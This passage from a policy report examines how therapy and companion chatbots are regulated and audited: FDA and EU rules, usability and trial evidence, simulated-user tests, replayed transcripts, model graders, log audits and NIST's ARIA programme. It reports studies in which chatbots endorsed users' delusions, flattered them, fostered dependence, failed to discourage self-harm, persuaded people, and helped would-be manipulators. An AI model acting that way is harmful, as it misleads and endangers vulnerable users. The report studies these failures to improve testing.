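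The standard can therefore cover slow harms, but only if someone identifies them. FDA staff who discussed ISO 14971 at the November 2025 meeting gave missed crises, misinterpreted symptoms and inadequate therapeutic content as examples of hazards. These are all software errors, and a chatbot that made none of them could still make a patient dependent. Krook describes another type of case, in which a chatbot gave weight-loss advice to someone with an eating disorder. The advice might have been fine for most people, and a list of software errors could easily omit it.

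A broader list has a precedent in the FDA's (2025) table of risks for digital therapies it already regulates, which includes "screen addiction" and poorer sleep. Manufacturers have to address these risks through clinical testing, software checks and labelling. Since screen addiction is so close to dependence, a maker of therapy chatbots can hardly say that dependence is too vague to count as a device risk. Quantifying the risk is harder than listing it, because it requires comparing users with similar people who don't have the app.

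Usability engineering, under the standard IEC 62366-1, does put the product in front of people. Manufacturers run small tests during development and then a final one, in which representative users carry out the tasks where a mistake could hurt someone. The standard doesn't fix a sample size. In its 2016 guidance on human factors, the FDA recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. If a problem affects a share p of users, the chance that at least one of n participants runs into it is:

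1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In a usability test with 15 participants, a problem that affects 10% of users has about a 79% chance of appearing, and one that affects 1% has about a 14% chance. That is good enough for finding a confusing button. But these tests typically last one session, and testers look for mistakes in use, so they could miss harm to a widower who uses his app correctly every evening. Testers also can't ask volunteers to develop a delusion, so the volunteers would have to act one out.

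Once a device is on sale, the Medical Device Regulation covers a wider range of problems than Article 15 of the AI Act. An incident includes any undesirable side effect, even if the device worked as designed. Manufacturers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 if someone died or deteriorated seriously and unexpectedly. Incident reporting suits reinforced delusions better than dependence, because there is no particular day when a widower becomes dependent. If a patient goes to hospital convinced that her neighbours are poisoning her, and her chat history shows the app agreeing with her for weeks, a doctor has something to report.

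Manufacturers must report trends in less serious effects. Suppose a manufacturer predicts in its technical documents that 5 of every 100 users will neglect their friends, and after an update the figure is 8. If the rise is statistically significant and could change the balance of benefit and risk, the manufacturer has to report it. But if it had predicted 8 from the start, there would be no rise to report, even if the figure among similar people without the app was 3. The Regulation also provides for clinical follow-up after sale, in which the manufacturer actively collects data on patients. Follow-up is probably the best suited of these tools to detecting dependence that develops slowly, if the manufacturer includes a comparison group.

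Updates complicate this because last year's trial may have tested a different model. In the US, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes, the tests for each and the acceptable results. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. However, the plan catches only the problems its tests measure. If the manufacturer promises only to repeat 1,000 fixed questions, a new model that answers them equally well but flatters patients more will pass. The Medical Device Regulation has no direct equivalent, though the AI Act treats some changes planned at the first assessment in a similar way.

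### People using a chatbot that knew the answer

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) gives some idea of how much a test can miss when it leaves out the user. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK short descriptions of medical situations, ten in all. Participants had to say which conditions might explain the symptoms and what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine.

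Given the full descriptions and no human user, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and they did worse at naming a relevant condition, which the control group did in about 47% of cases.

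In the earlier terms for accuracy, these models had a statistical accuracy of about 95% at naming conditions and a task accuracy of about a third. Their effect was at least 12 percentage points worse than that of an ordinary web search.

Both the users and the models contributed to the failures. People left out symptoms they didn't know were important. The models often mentioned the right condition along with wrong ones, and users failed to pick it out. GPT-4o suggested at least one relevant condition in about 66% of its conversations, but far fewer of its users gave one in their final answers. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described similar symptoms of bleeding in the brain, and the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

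Bean and colleagues then replaced the people with simulated users given the same descriptions and instructions. The simulated users named a relevant condition in about 61% of cases, nearly twice the rate of real people, and their results poorly predicted which situations real people would get wrong. Scores on medical exam questions didn't predict the failures either. A company that tested its product only with simulated users would therefore have expected it to be helpful, even though real people did no better with it than with a search engine.

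The participants weren't ill, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully, or less. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing facts. These limitations are reasons to repeat the experiment with current models, but they don't justify a manufacturer going back to simulated users, because only results from real people could show that a simulation had become accurate enough.

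### The FDA's advisory committee

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. By then, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices with AI, but none that used generative AI for a mental health condition. The agency asked the members to consider an imaginary product, a prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who are not in therapy (FDA, *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee*, 2025). The patient in the scenario has refused to see a therapist and would use the chatbot alone at home.

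The committee members dealt with length mainly as use over weeks and months. The risks they listed included overuse, dependence, and unhealthy one-sided relationships with a chatbot that a patient has come to see as a person. They suggested warnings against overuse and discussed limits on screen time. The summaries contain no view on how many turns a conversation should last or how to test the fiftieth turn. Speakers from outside the committee were more specific about what can happen in a chat. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, described patients whose relationships with AI tools undermined their plans to see more people. Two researchers presented evidence that general-purpose models can reinforce delusions.

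The committee thought that a waiting list may not be an ideal comparator in a trial. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, while chatbot users get attention as well as therapy. A comparison with patients who get a friendly weekly phone call from a student would show how much the therapy adds. According to Mondaq's *The AI Chatbot Is In*, FDA speakers proposed double-blind trials with a placebo, in which neither patients nor researchers know who is getting the real treatment. A placebo chatbot is hard to design, though, because it also has to talk, and kind, sensible conversation may itself help patients.

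The members also wanted trials to exclude few people, so that participants resemble real patients. They asked for the rate at which a device misses safety events, and for outcomes beyond the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire, such as how well people function in daily life. For versions sold without a prescription, they wanted high-quality trials by independent investigators over a substantial period. They considered those versions much riskier, especially one that would diagnose and treat several conditions by itself, and they were very uncomfortable with unsupervised use by children. A trial that met all these requests would come close to what is needed to detect dependence.

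The committee wanted manufacturers to collect the same kinds of evidence after approval as before, and to follow trends over time, including signs of overuse. Law360 reports that one member, Omer Liran, wanted the FDA to watch for increased isolation, fewer friendships and psychosis triggered by AI. A doctor wouldn't normally report a lost friendship as a side effect, so someone would have to ask patients about it at regular intervals.

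Speakers disagreed somewhat about how much to leave until after approval. Michael Abrams, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told the committee that the FDA should examine changes in a model's behaviour before authorising the device because, he said, the agency too often approves first and evaluates problems later. Two speakers from MIT wanted manufacturers to open their systems to outside testers, who could use simulated patients to rehearse crises. Given what Bean and colleagues found, such simulations seem useful for discovering rare failures but poor for estimating how often real patients will experience them. On warnings, committee member Tom Maddox argued that reminders alone can't overcome automation bias and that regulators may have to limit what these systems do.

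### The discussion paper and the first pilot

The FDA's main response so far is a discussion paper on all generative AI devices, published on 18 August 2026. The agency would judge risk on two scales: how far the software directs or takes action, and how bad the consequences of relying on a wrong output could be. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA recognises a chatbot can move along the first scale as it talks, starting with general information and becoming more directive.

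This is one of the few places where a regulator treats the course of a conversation as a factor in a product's risk. Suppose a chatbot mentions in its second reply that some people find a walk helpful, and in its fifteenth advises the patient to stop taking her tablets until she has seen her doctor. An assessor who judged the product by its opening replies would put it in too low a risk category. The FDA also asks about tools that direct people to care, which can do harm by sending too few patients or too many. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists anxiety and a gradual loss of trust among the harms of sending too many.

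The FDA is considering a model for pre-sale evidence that is based on how doctors qualify. A device would first be tested on benchmarks for knowledge, safety and communication, then undergo some form of clinical confirmation. This could be a trial with patients, but the FDA doesn't think every device will need one. Cheaper options include running the device on old patient records, or silently alongside real care. *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, points out that neither works for a conversational device, because a recorded patient can't answer a new question.

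The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. For effects that take a year to appear, there may be no practical alternative. But the first patients would bear the risk, and the approach is only worthwhile if the monitoring can detect the harm. Periodic benchmark tests, one of the options in the paper, would not detect dependence.

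None of this is policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the web page that accompanies the paper, says that it is neither draft nor final guidance. The law firm Covington, in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), thinks formal policy could take months or years, and notes that the FDA leaves open which generative AI functions count as devices. The agency does say that manufacturers must evaluate the finished device and not just the model inside it, which is sensible because the same model can be emotionally distant in one product and clingy in another. The comment period closed on 19 October, and Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that the agency received hundreds of comments.

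The FDA has not authorised any chatbot for mental health care, according to a *Science & Tech Spotlight* published on 20 November 2026 by GAO, Congress's audit office. One unauthorised product, Unpacked, is nevertheless treating patients under an FDA pilot called TEMPO, which lets selected companies supply unauthorised devices while they collect data. The devices must pose no serious risk, and patients must give enhanced consent, according to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* describes Unpacked as a voice agent that delivers 20-minute therapy sessions by telephone to people on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for older people. Clinicians review the sessions and can take over.

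Limbic, the company behind Unpacked, has published a randomised study of its therapy agents. According to Innolitics, 227 volunteers with low mood or similar worries each had one session with a human therapist, an ordinary language model, or the same model inside Limbic's software, which checks both the user's messages and the model's. Twenty-two clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted the sessions. Limbic's version averaged 4.5 on a standard scale of therapists' competence, compared with 3.2 for the ordinary model, and also scored higher than the human therapists.

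This study is about as good as grading a whole transcript gets, because it used real people, unscripted conversations, random assignment and blinded expert judges. But the clinicians rated how the therapy was done, and nobody measured whether the volunteers got better. One session also can't show whether people become dependent.

The company also used a language model to rate 19,674 conversations by 8,920 users of its existing products. That is about two conversations per user, so few of them can have been long-term users. Limbic excludes patients with psychotic disorders or suicidal thoughts from Unpacked, which protects them but means the pilot will provide little evidence about reinforced delusions. It may provide more about dependence, since Limbic will collect data on outcomes, safety and patterns of use, though someone would still need to compare its patients with similar people receiving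 other care.

### Medical devices under the amended AI Act

A therapy chatbot in class IIa or above must meet both the EU's medical device rules and the AI Act. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act added Article 2(13), which lets the Commission limit specific requirements of the Act, including those in Articles 9 to 15, for products that already have their own safety law. The Commission can do this only if the product law gives equivalent or higher protection on the point concerned and the limitation does not reduce the Act's overall protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this covers.

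Device makers will have a good argument about accuracy, because a trial showing that a chatbot relieves depression is better evidence of task accuracy than any score for its replies. The argument is weaker if the manufacturer relied on studies of an "equivalent" chatbot, or if its trial lasted four weeks and patients use the product for years. The Commission could deal with this by limiting Article 15 only for devices that their manufacturers have tested on patients. It would also have to consider what else would be lost, such as the duty to declare accuracy metrics in the instructions. Device law is mainly about health and safety, so the Commission would also need to consider whether it protects other fundamental rights equally well.

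Where the AI Act's requirements still apply, the notified body that examines the clinical evidence can also examine accuracy and robustness. The same assessor may therefore see a benchmark score of 95% alongside a trial in which patients did no better with the software than with a leaflet.

The amendment also obliges the Commission to request standards that help manufacturers comply with both laws. A joint standard for medical AI could allow a clinical trial as evidence of accuracy and require a robustness test in which real patients forget symptoms, argue or come back every night. It would be easier to write a standard that lets manufacturers meet Article 15 with benchmark scores and leaves testing with patients to the clinical evaluation.

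## How proposed audits examine whole conversations

Medical device rules can require a company to test its chatbot on patients, but most chatbots are not medical devices. For other chatbots, researchers and public bodies have developed three kinds of audit that examine more than single replies. In the first, a language model plays the user. In the second, auditors study real users' past conversations. In the third, testers combine scripted prompts, deliberate attacks and ordinary use in one programme.

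| Audit | Who talks with the chatbot | Main cost | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | A model with a profile and a goal | Computing time | Whether real people would react the same way |
| Conversation logs | Real users, in private | Protecting privacy and checking results by hand | What the users would have done without the chatbot |
| Staged programme | Scripts, attackers and volunteers | Testers' and annotators' time | What happens over months of use |

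### A language model in the user's place

An audit with simulated users usually goes like this:

1. The tester gives a model a profile and a goal. It might play a widower of 74 who sleeps badly, wants company and mentions choir practice only if someone asks.
2. This model and the tested chatbot write to each other for, say, 30 turns.
3. A grader, usually another model, scores the transcript for behaviours such as encouraging him to stay at home.

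A tester can run 1,000 of these conversations overnight and simulate a suicidal crisis without putting anyone at risk. Long conversations take disproportionately more computing because the model processes the whole exchange before each reply. Ten times as many turns means processing about a hundred times as much text, unless the software stores its earlier work.

*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) uses structured conversations of this kind to test how chatbots respond to delusions. The test has 16 cases of 12 turns each, and model graders score whether the chatbot confirms the delusion, enables harm or steps in to offer help. Twelve turns may be too few, since some of the models Tang and colleagues tested gave in to a stubborn user much later.

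*AI Psychosis* (2026) scores the user's messages for signs of delusion, rather than scoring the chatbot. A model plays the user, imitating the style of real users. In one exchange, the chatbot says that someone called Mira feels "like someone who's been real all along". If the user's scores rise from message to message, the test has measured something closer to an effect of the whole conversation. But the result depends on how well the model imitates real users.

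Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tests persuasion on both people and a model imitating them, so the results can be compared. The researchers recruited 8,913 participants, who rated their agreement with statements such as "disposable plastic products should be completely banned" from 1 to 10. A model posing as a helpful assistant then tried to move each person towards the opposite view over more than five turns. The researchers repeated the test with OpenAI's o4-mini in the participant's role, giving it starting opinions drawn from the participants' own. The table shows how often opinions moved in the intended direction.

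| Model doing the persuading | People persuaded (%) | Simulated voters persuaded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.1 | 93.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.3 | 88.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.4 | 85.6 |
| o4-mini | 54.3 | 54.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.1 | 87.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 47.2 | 61.8 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 47.2 | 66.4 |
| GPT-4o | 43.5 | 89.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 41.1 | 49.1 |

Simulated voters were much easier to persuade than people. Shanghai AI Lab concludes that they can't directly stand in for people, but sees potential in them if researchers can correct for the difference, because both sets of results follow a similar trend. A single correction wouldn't be enough, since the gap is 46 points for GPT-4o and less than 1 point for o4-mini, which was arguing with a copy of itself. Of the nine models, GPT-4o is the second most persuasive with simulated voters and the second least persuasive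 with people.

These differences would determine which models pass. The lab suggests a warning threshold at a persuasion rate of 60%. One of the nine models crosses it when tested with people, compared with seven when tested with simulated voters. Even the figures for people don't strictly measure the models' effects, because the test had no control group.

The benchmark in *Agentic Relationship Harm* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) tests whether an AI agent will help a user deceive, isolate or control another person. Half of its 110 prompts came from would-be manipulators ("Help me keep someone emotionally hooked on me") and half from people who wanted protection from such treatment. An agent running on Llama 3.2, a freely available model, gave harmful help on 69% of the manipulators' prompts and 2% of the others. In a further 40 scripted conversations, it gave harmful help in 30% of those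 where the user was a manipulator.

This benchmark leaves out the user, who is the one at risk from a flattering companion app. Its 40 conversations also follow fixed scripts, so they can't show how a user would respond to what the agent says. But the benchmark does show why a grader needs the context of a reply. Advice on keeping a relationship secret can protect a victim of abuse or help an abuser, and the wording may be nearly the same.

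### How closely simulated users resemble people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people take the place of the simulated customers in a well-known test of customer-service agents. The people and the simulators tried to complete the same 165 tasks, such as changing a flight, with the same agent. The researchers then scored 31 simulators from 0 to 100 on how closely they resembled people. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

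The overall score is an average of six parts, four of which measure behaviour. For each habit, such as politeness, the researchers compare one figure for the simulator (M) with one for people (H):

Similarity = 2 × the smaller of M and H ÷ (M + H) × 100

If people apologise in 20% of their messages and a simulator does so in 60%, the similarity score is 2 × 20 ÷ (20 + 60) × 100 = 50. On communication style, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored only 45.1, compared with 87.4 for people. Even a score of 100 wouldn't prove that a simulator is realistic. If half of all customers are furious and half are calm, a simulator that is always mildly annoyed could match the overall figure without behaving like any of them.

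Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start, were seldom unsure, and quietly changed course when the agent made a mistake, whereas people would have complained. This made the agent look more successful than it was with real customers. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating people.

Simulated users who are too agreeable would distort different audits in opposite directions. Such a voter makes a persuasive chatbot look more dangerous than it is, as in the Shanghai test. In an audit of a health chatbot, an overly agreeable patient lists every symptom at once and never argues, so the chatbot looks safer than it is. Bean and colleagues found something like this when their simulated patients did much better than real ones. An auditor therefore can't treat simulated results as a cautious estimate without knowing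 whether they overstate or understate the risk.

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) points out that simulated conversations might each seem realistic even though the whole set differs from what real users write, so checking them one at a time isn't enough. For example, a thousand conversations with a polite, articulate widower could all pass inspection, but none would include a user who is drunk, sarcastic or writing in a second language. The paper proposes giving simulated and real users the same tasks and comparing the two groups. It supplies about 1,000 real conversations from 16 areas of use for this comparison.

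*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more favourable to simulated users and concludes that they can be an effective, cheap substitute for people in judging how well assistants help with tasks. That may well hold when comparing two assistants that help people write a report. Persuasion is harder to test, because the simulated user has to change its opinion as much as a person would, and for similar reasons.

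### Replaying real conversations

An auditor can use messages from real users instead of inventing them. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used transcripts from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. They selected 589 stretches of conversation, mostly about 20 messages long. At each user message, they gave the model being tested the original conversation up to that point and graded its reply. They then restored the original chatbot's reply before moving to the user's next message.

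How Moore and colleagues chose the conversations strongly affects the results. In the original transcripts, mostly from GPT-4o, the chatbot showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's delusion, at 86.2% of the points tested. When the researchers reran GPT-4o at the same points, the figure was 50.3%. They expected a fall because they had deliberately picked conversations that went badly. The newer GPT-5.4 scored 15.6%, a real improvement on 50.3%. But an auditor who compared GPT-5.4 with the original transcripts would report a gain of about 71 points, about half of which also appeared when GPT-4o was rerun.

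Longer histories made some chatbot behaviour worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage a suicidal user from self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Part of this increase may reflect the choice of conversations, since the longer test could include only those with enough earlier messages. But the researchers found that extra length increased delusional behaviour even after they controlled for the chatbot's earlier behaviour in the conversation. A test limited to 20 messages would probably miss some failures that heavy users encounter.

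Replaying a transcript uses a real person's messages, but unlike a simulated user, that person can't react to what the new model says. If the new model advises a man to ring his sister, his next message still responds to the old chatbot's praise for his theory. The test therefore shows how a model behaves when it joins a harmful conversation partway through, but not whether it would have started or ended one.

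### What model graders get right

All these audits need someone to decide what counts as endorsing a delusion or encouraging dependence. Moore and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as the grader, with instructions and cut-offs from earlier work in which a model's verdicts matched those of most human annotators 77.9% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so researchers often report kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

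κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The reported kappa was 0.566, which implies chance agreement of about 49%. The model therefore closed a little over half of the gap between chance and perfect agreement. That is enough to detect a fall from 50% to 16%, but not a 2-point difference between two chatbots.

People don't agree very well on these questions either. Tan and colleagues had three people label 60 of the agent's answers. Pairs of annotators agreed 98% of the time on average about whether the agent had refused, but 81% of the time about whether it had given harmful help. For harmful help, a measure similar to kappa was only 0.49. Someone who asks how to "regain control of the conversation" with a partner who is pulling away might be manipulative or just anxious, and the annotators had to judge the answer without knowing which.

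Changing the grader can change the result. GPT-4o mini classed 69% of the answers to the would-be manipulators as harmful, while GPT-5.4 classed 36% that way. With both graders, a general safety instruction helped and a filter designed for relationships helped more, so the rankings of the safeguards were more dependable than the percentages. If a standard allowed harmful help in at most 40% of cases, the same agent would fail with GPT-4o mini and pass with GPT-5.4. A standard would have to specify the grader as well as the limit, and require that the grader be rechecked against human judgments whenever the grading model changed.

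### Finding rare patterns in conversation logs

A chatbot's provider has records of all its users' conversations, far too many for people to read. Auditors can have a model flag the suspicious ones and then check those by hand. Sharma and colleagues used models to grade 1.5 million conversations with Claude. A study this large helps find patterns too rare to appear in a test with a few hundred volunteers, but a grader's mistakes also distort the results most when a pattern is rare.

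Suppose a chatbot reinforces a user's delusion in one conversation out of 1,000, and an auditor has a million conversations to check. A grader that catches 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 1% of all other conversations produces 900 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so about 8% of the flags are correct. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each flag, checking them all takes about 1,800 hours.

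The auditor can try to correct the total without reading everything:

True rate = (flag rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (1.089% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) = 0.1%, which is correct. But if the auditor thinks the false alarm rate is 1.05% instead of 1%, the estimate falls by more than half, to about 0.04%. Logs are therefore much better for finding examples than for counting them, unless people also check large random samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations.

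Even a perfect count would not show what the chatbot caused. Suppose users who spend more than two hours a day with a companion app write about hopelessness four times as often as other users. The app may be making them hopeless, or people who already feel hopeless may use it more. Following the same people over time helps only partly, because the record starts when they install the app and stops when they leave. If a widower stops writing, the record doesn't show whether he has gone back to choir practice or ended up in hospital.

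A company could learn more from an experiment that randomly gives some users a less flattering version and uses the logs to compare what happens to the two groups.

Privacy also limits log audits. Before publishing any conversations, Moore and colleagues used software to replace names and other identifying details. Eight researchers then checked the conversations by hand and removed details the software had missed. They judged that they could not do this reliably for longer histories, so those were not released. Someone who writes 400 messages about his job, his street and his quarrel with his brother is easy to recognise even without his name. Outside researchers can therefore study the short extracts, but not the long histories in which the team found more failures.

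An auditor working inside the company could read the full histories and take away only totals, but would need the company's permission or a legal right to do so. Users can also donate their conversations, but this is slow, and the people who volunteer may be unusual. The 18 people in *DelusionEval* had all suffered harm, so their transcripts can't be used to estimate how common such harm is.

### NIST's staged tests

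The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has combined several methods in a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, or ARIA. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. Each application had to do at least one of three tasks: discuss a TV series without spoilers, plan meals or plan a trip. These harmless tasks stood in for more serious ones. For example, a chatbot that reveals the end of a series might also reveal private information.

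The pilot had three stages. In model testing, an engineer sent the application a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make it break its rules. In field testing, people used it as they normally would and filled in a questionnaire. Seven annotators then assessed 508 conversations. According to NIST's *ARIA Annotation*, they began by judging whether the application had broken a guardrail, meaning a rule about what it must share or withhold. They couldn't tell in about 15% of their initial answers to this question (NIST, 2025).

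NIST combines the results in its Contextual Robustness Index. It defines contextual robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance in a variety of circumstances, including real-world contexts and users' expectations. This is close to the broad reading of Article 15(4), under which a system has to cope with ordinary human behaviour. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how the index works, using three applications, 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 annotated sessions. The index converts every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier, and combines the answers into a score for each of three stages. The highest stage score becomes the application's overall score.

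| | Trip planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, since each had a different task. Comparing a single application's results across tests is more informative. The meal planner did badly with scripted prompts but fairly well with ordinary users. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems that the annotators spotted, or that the script may have been unlike real use. The first explanation would be worrying in a test of persuasion, because people who have been misled are unlikely to report it.

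Taking the highest score is a sensible precaution because good results with friendly users can't cancel out bad results with attackers. But within each of the two stages that involve people, the index combines annotators' judgements with testers' impressions. In the TV guide's field test, annotators gave 3.58 and users gave 5.00, for a stage score of 4.29. If annotators gave a flattering chatbot a 7 and the users it flattered gave it a 1, its stage score would be about 4.

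The NIST pilot collected some information on influence. Annotators could record whether a reply might seem confident or persuasive to the user, and field testers said how likely they were to cook the recommended meal or take the recommended trip. NIST left both out of the example scores, which cover only whether the applications were valid and reliable. The question about cooking comes closest to measuring the effect of a whole conversation, but NIST asked it only after the chat and had nothing to compare the answers with.

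NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using ARIA for oversight, reporting or certification. Greenberg and colleagues add that nobody should use the scores to rank models, because they don't yet account for uncertainty. ARIA had 19 field testers across three applications, so that uncertainty must be large. Standards writers can mainly use the programme as a model for organising a test. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations, and a month earlier it had asked for comments on a separate four-stage method for designing tests around real-world risks, according to UMBC (2026), a university in Maryland.

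A European drafter could borrow ARIA's three stages and add a persuasion measure to the last one. Field testers could state their plans before and after the conversation, and a second group could plan their meals without the chatbot. NIST already has the questionnaire but would need many more people than it recruited for the pilot.

### What ISO/IEC 42119 adds

Auditors also need a common way to plan tests and record the results. ISO and IEC are developing a series on testing AI, numbered 42119. Its *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) applies existing software-testing standards to AI systems. The tester identifies the risks, chooses tests to match them and documents the work in a standard form. For the savings chatbot, the tester could list "users leave expensive debt unpaid" as a risk, and another auditor could later see how the tester had checked for it.

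Part 2 is less likely to help the tester design that test. Its table of contents has headings for data quality, AI models and general software techniques, but none for whole conversations or effects on users. A provider could follow the process carefully and still use a test that scores single replies. Other parts of the series cover verification and validation, and red teaming.

The part most relevant to chatbots, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, is still a draft. It will cover the quality, including the safety, of generative systems that take and return text. It will use red teaming, which can involve long conversations, and will include methods for interpreting results. But it builds on ISO/IEC 23282, the draft whose metrics mostly compare one text with another. Part 8 would be a natural place to require that simulated users and model graders be checked against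 people, since any chatbot auditor who uses these tools faces the same problems.

### Outside auditors and access to data

Who carries out an audit matters as much as the method, because a provider can choose a docile simulated user and a lenient grader. Belli (2026), who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, draws on that experience in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*. Social media companies once voluntarily let outside researchers use some of their data, but later withdrew much of that access. Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers in 2021, Twitter ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta shut down its monitoring tool CrowdTangle in 2024. In the EU, by contrast, the Digital Services Act gave researchers a legal route to platforms' data.

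Belli thinks chatbot regulation is repeating the voluntary stage. Under the AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on advanced models, companies mostly run their own evaluations, choose the methods and decide what counts as harmful. Chatbots are also harder to study from outside than social media. A researcher can collect public posts and see what an algorithm promotes, but only the user and the company see a private chat. The Digital Services Act places its strongest duties on the largest online services, such as major platforms and search engines, so it would probably not open the records of a small companion app.

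American campaigners have concentrated on testing and disclosure. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) points out that no federal law specifically requires companies to test chatbots for harm to children. The group wants Congress to make companies evaluate their chatbots' safety for minors and publish the results. It cites an October 2026 review by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, which found that ChatGPT for Teens did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a helpline or a professional. Outsiders can look for that kind of failure with an ordinary account, but they can't find out how many teenagers it has affected, and a right to data would help most with that.

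A publication requirement alone still lets the company choose the method. California's SB 1119 goes further by requiring independent audits of larger companies from 2029. Those audits will need to keep covering a product after it passes to another company. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that the companion-app company Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, but that other companies may continue to use its technology under licence.

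Companies can object to the cost. Almost any company can afford tests with simulated users, but a study with thousands of people might cost more than a small app earns. Exempting small companies would be a mistake, since a small app can have very devoted users. It might be better to require cheap simulated tests from everyone, and studies with people once an app has enough users or the simulated tests reveal a serious problem.

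Confidentiality is a more complicated objection because it covers both the company's secrets and the users'. An auditor can test a chatbot without seeing how its model works, so long as the company confirms that customers get the same version. But conversation logs may contain things that users have told nobody else, and giving them to an auditor creates another place they can leak from. Keeping the logs on the company's computers reduces that risk, but then the company controls what the auditor sees. The law would have to penalise companies that withhold records and let auditors choose their own samples.

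The most serious difficulty is that auditors have no agreed standard. Belli recommends following the example of EU food law, which defines "safe" and has national authorities take samples to check. Inspectors who test milk for bacteria have a legal limit and a reliable laboratory method. Neither exists for testing a chatbot for persuasion, so an auditor would have to choose a simulated user, a grader and a limit. Two honest auditors could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same product, and a company free to pick its auditor would soon learn to hire the one more likely to pass it.

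This is a good reason for auditors not to issue certificates yet, but they should still get access now. They can publish what they measured, and how, without declaring that a product has passed. Standards writers need these measurements to decide which simulated users and graders to trust. The history of social media suggests that companies won't keep supplying the data unless the law requires it.

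## What a conformity test for conversation-level effects would need

Two laboratories will reach the same verdict on a chatbot only if the test specifies what to measure, on whom, and compared with what. For example, a bank might sell its own investment fund, earn a fee on it, and offer customers a chatbot that answers questions about saving. A useful test would check whether talking with the chatbot shifts customers towards the bank's fund by more than a set amount. Financial advice is not on the AI Act's high-risk list, so this example assumes that the chatbot also assesses whether customers can repay a loan, which is on the list.

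### The outcome

The testers first have to choose one main outcome. For the bank, it could be the answer to "How likely are you to put your savings into this bank's fund?", from 0 (certainly won't) to 100 (certainly will). A rating is easy to collect and can reveal small shifts. The testers also don't need to decide which investment is best for each customer; they only need to know which one the bank profits from.

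People don't always do what they say, so a second outcome should involve money. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured real donations to Save the Children and found AI nearly three times as effective at raising them as canvassers from a professional fundraising firm. In the bank's trial, customers could stake a small bonus on the fund. But a yes-or-no choice carries less information than a rating. If 20% of customers would choose the fund anyway, ruling out a rise of 2 percentage points takes about 4,950 people per group at the error rates used below.

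The testers must fix the main outcome in advance, because a provider that can choose among results will choose a favorable one. A chatbot whose true effect is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing on a single outcome, but about a 40% chance if the provider may report the best of ten unrelated outcomes.

An average rating can hide large shifts in opposite directions, so the testers should also report how many customers moved more than, say, 20 points towards the fund. The rating would also miss the man who invested instead of clearing his credit card if he chose another bank's fund. Asking people with expensive debt whether they plan to repay it would identify him.

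### The people

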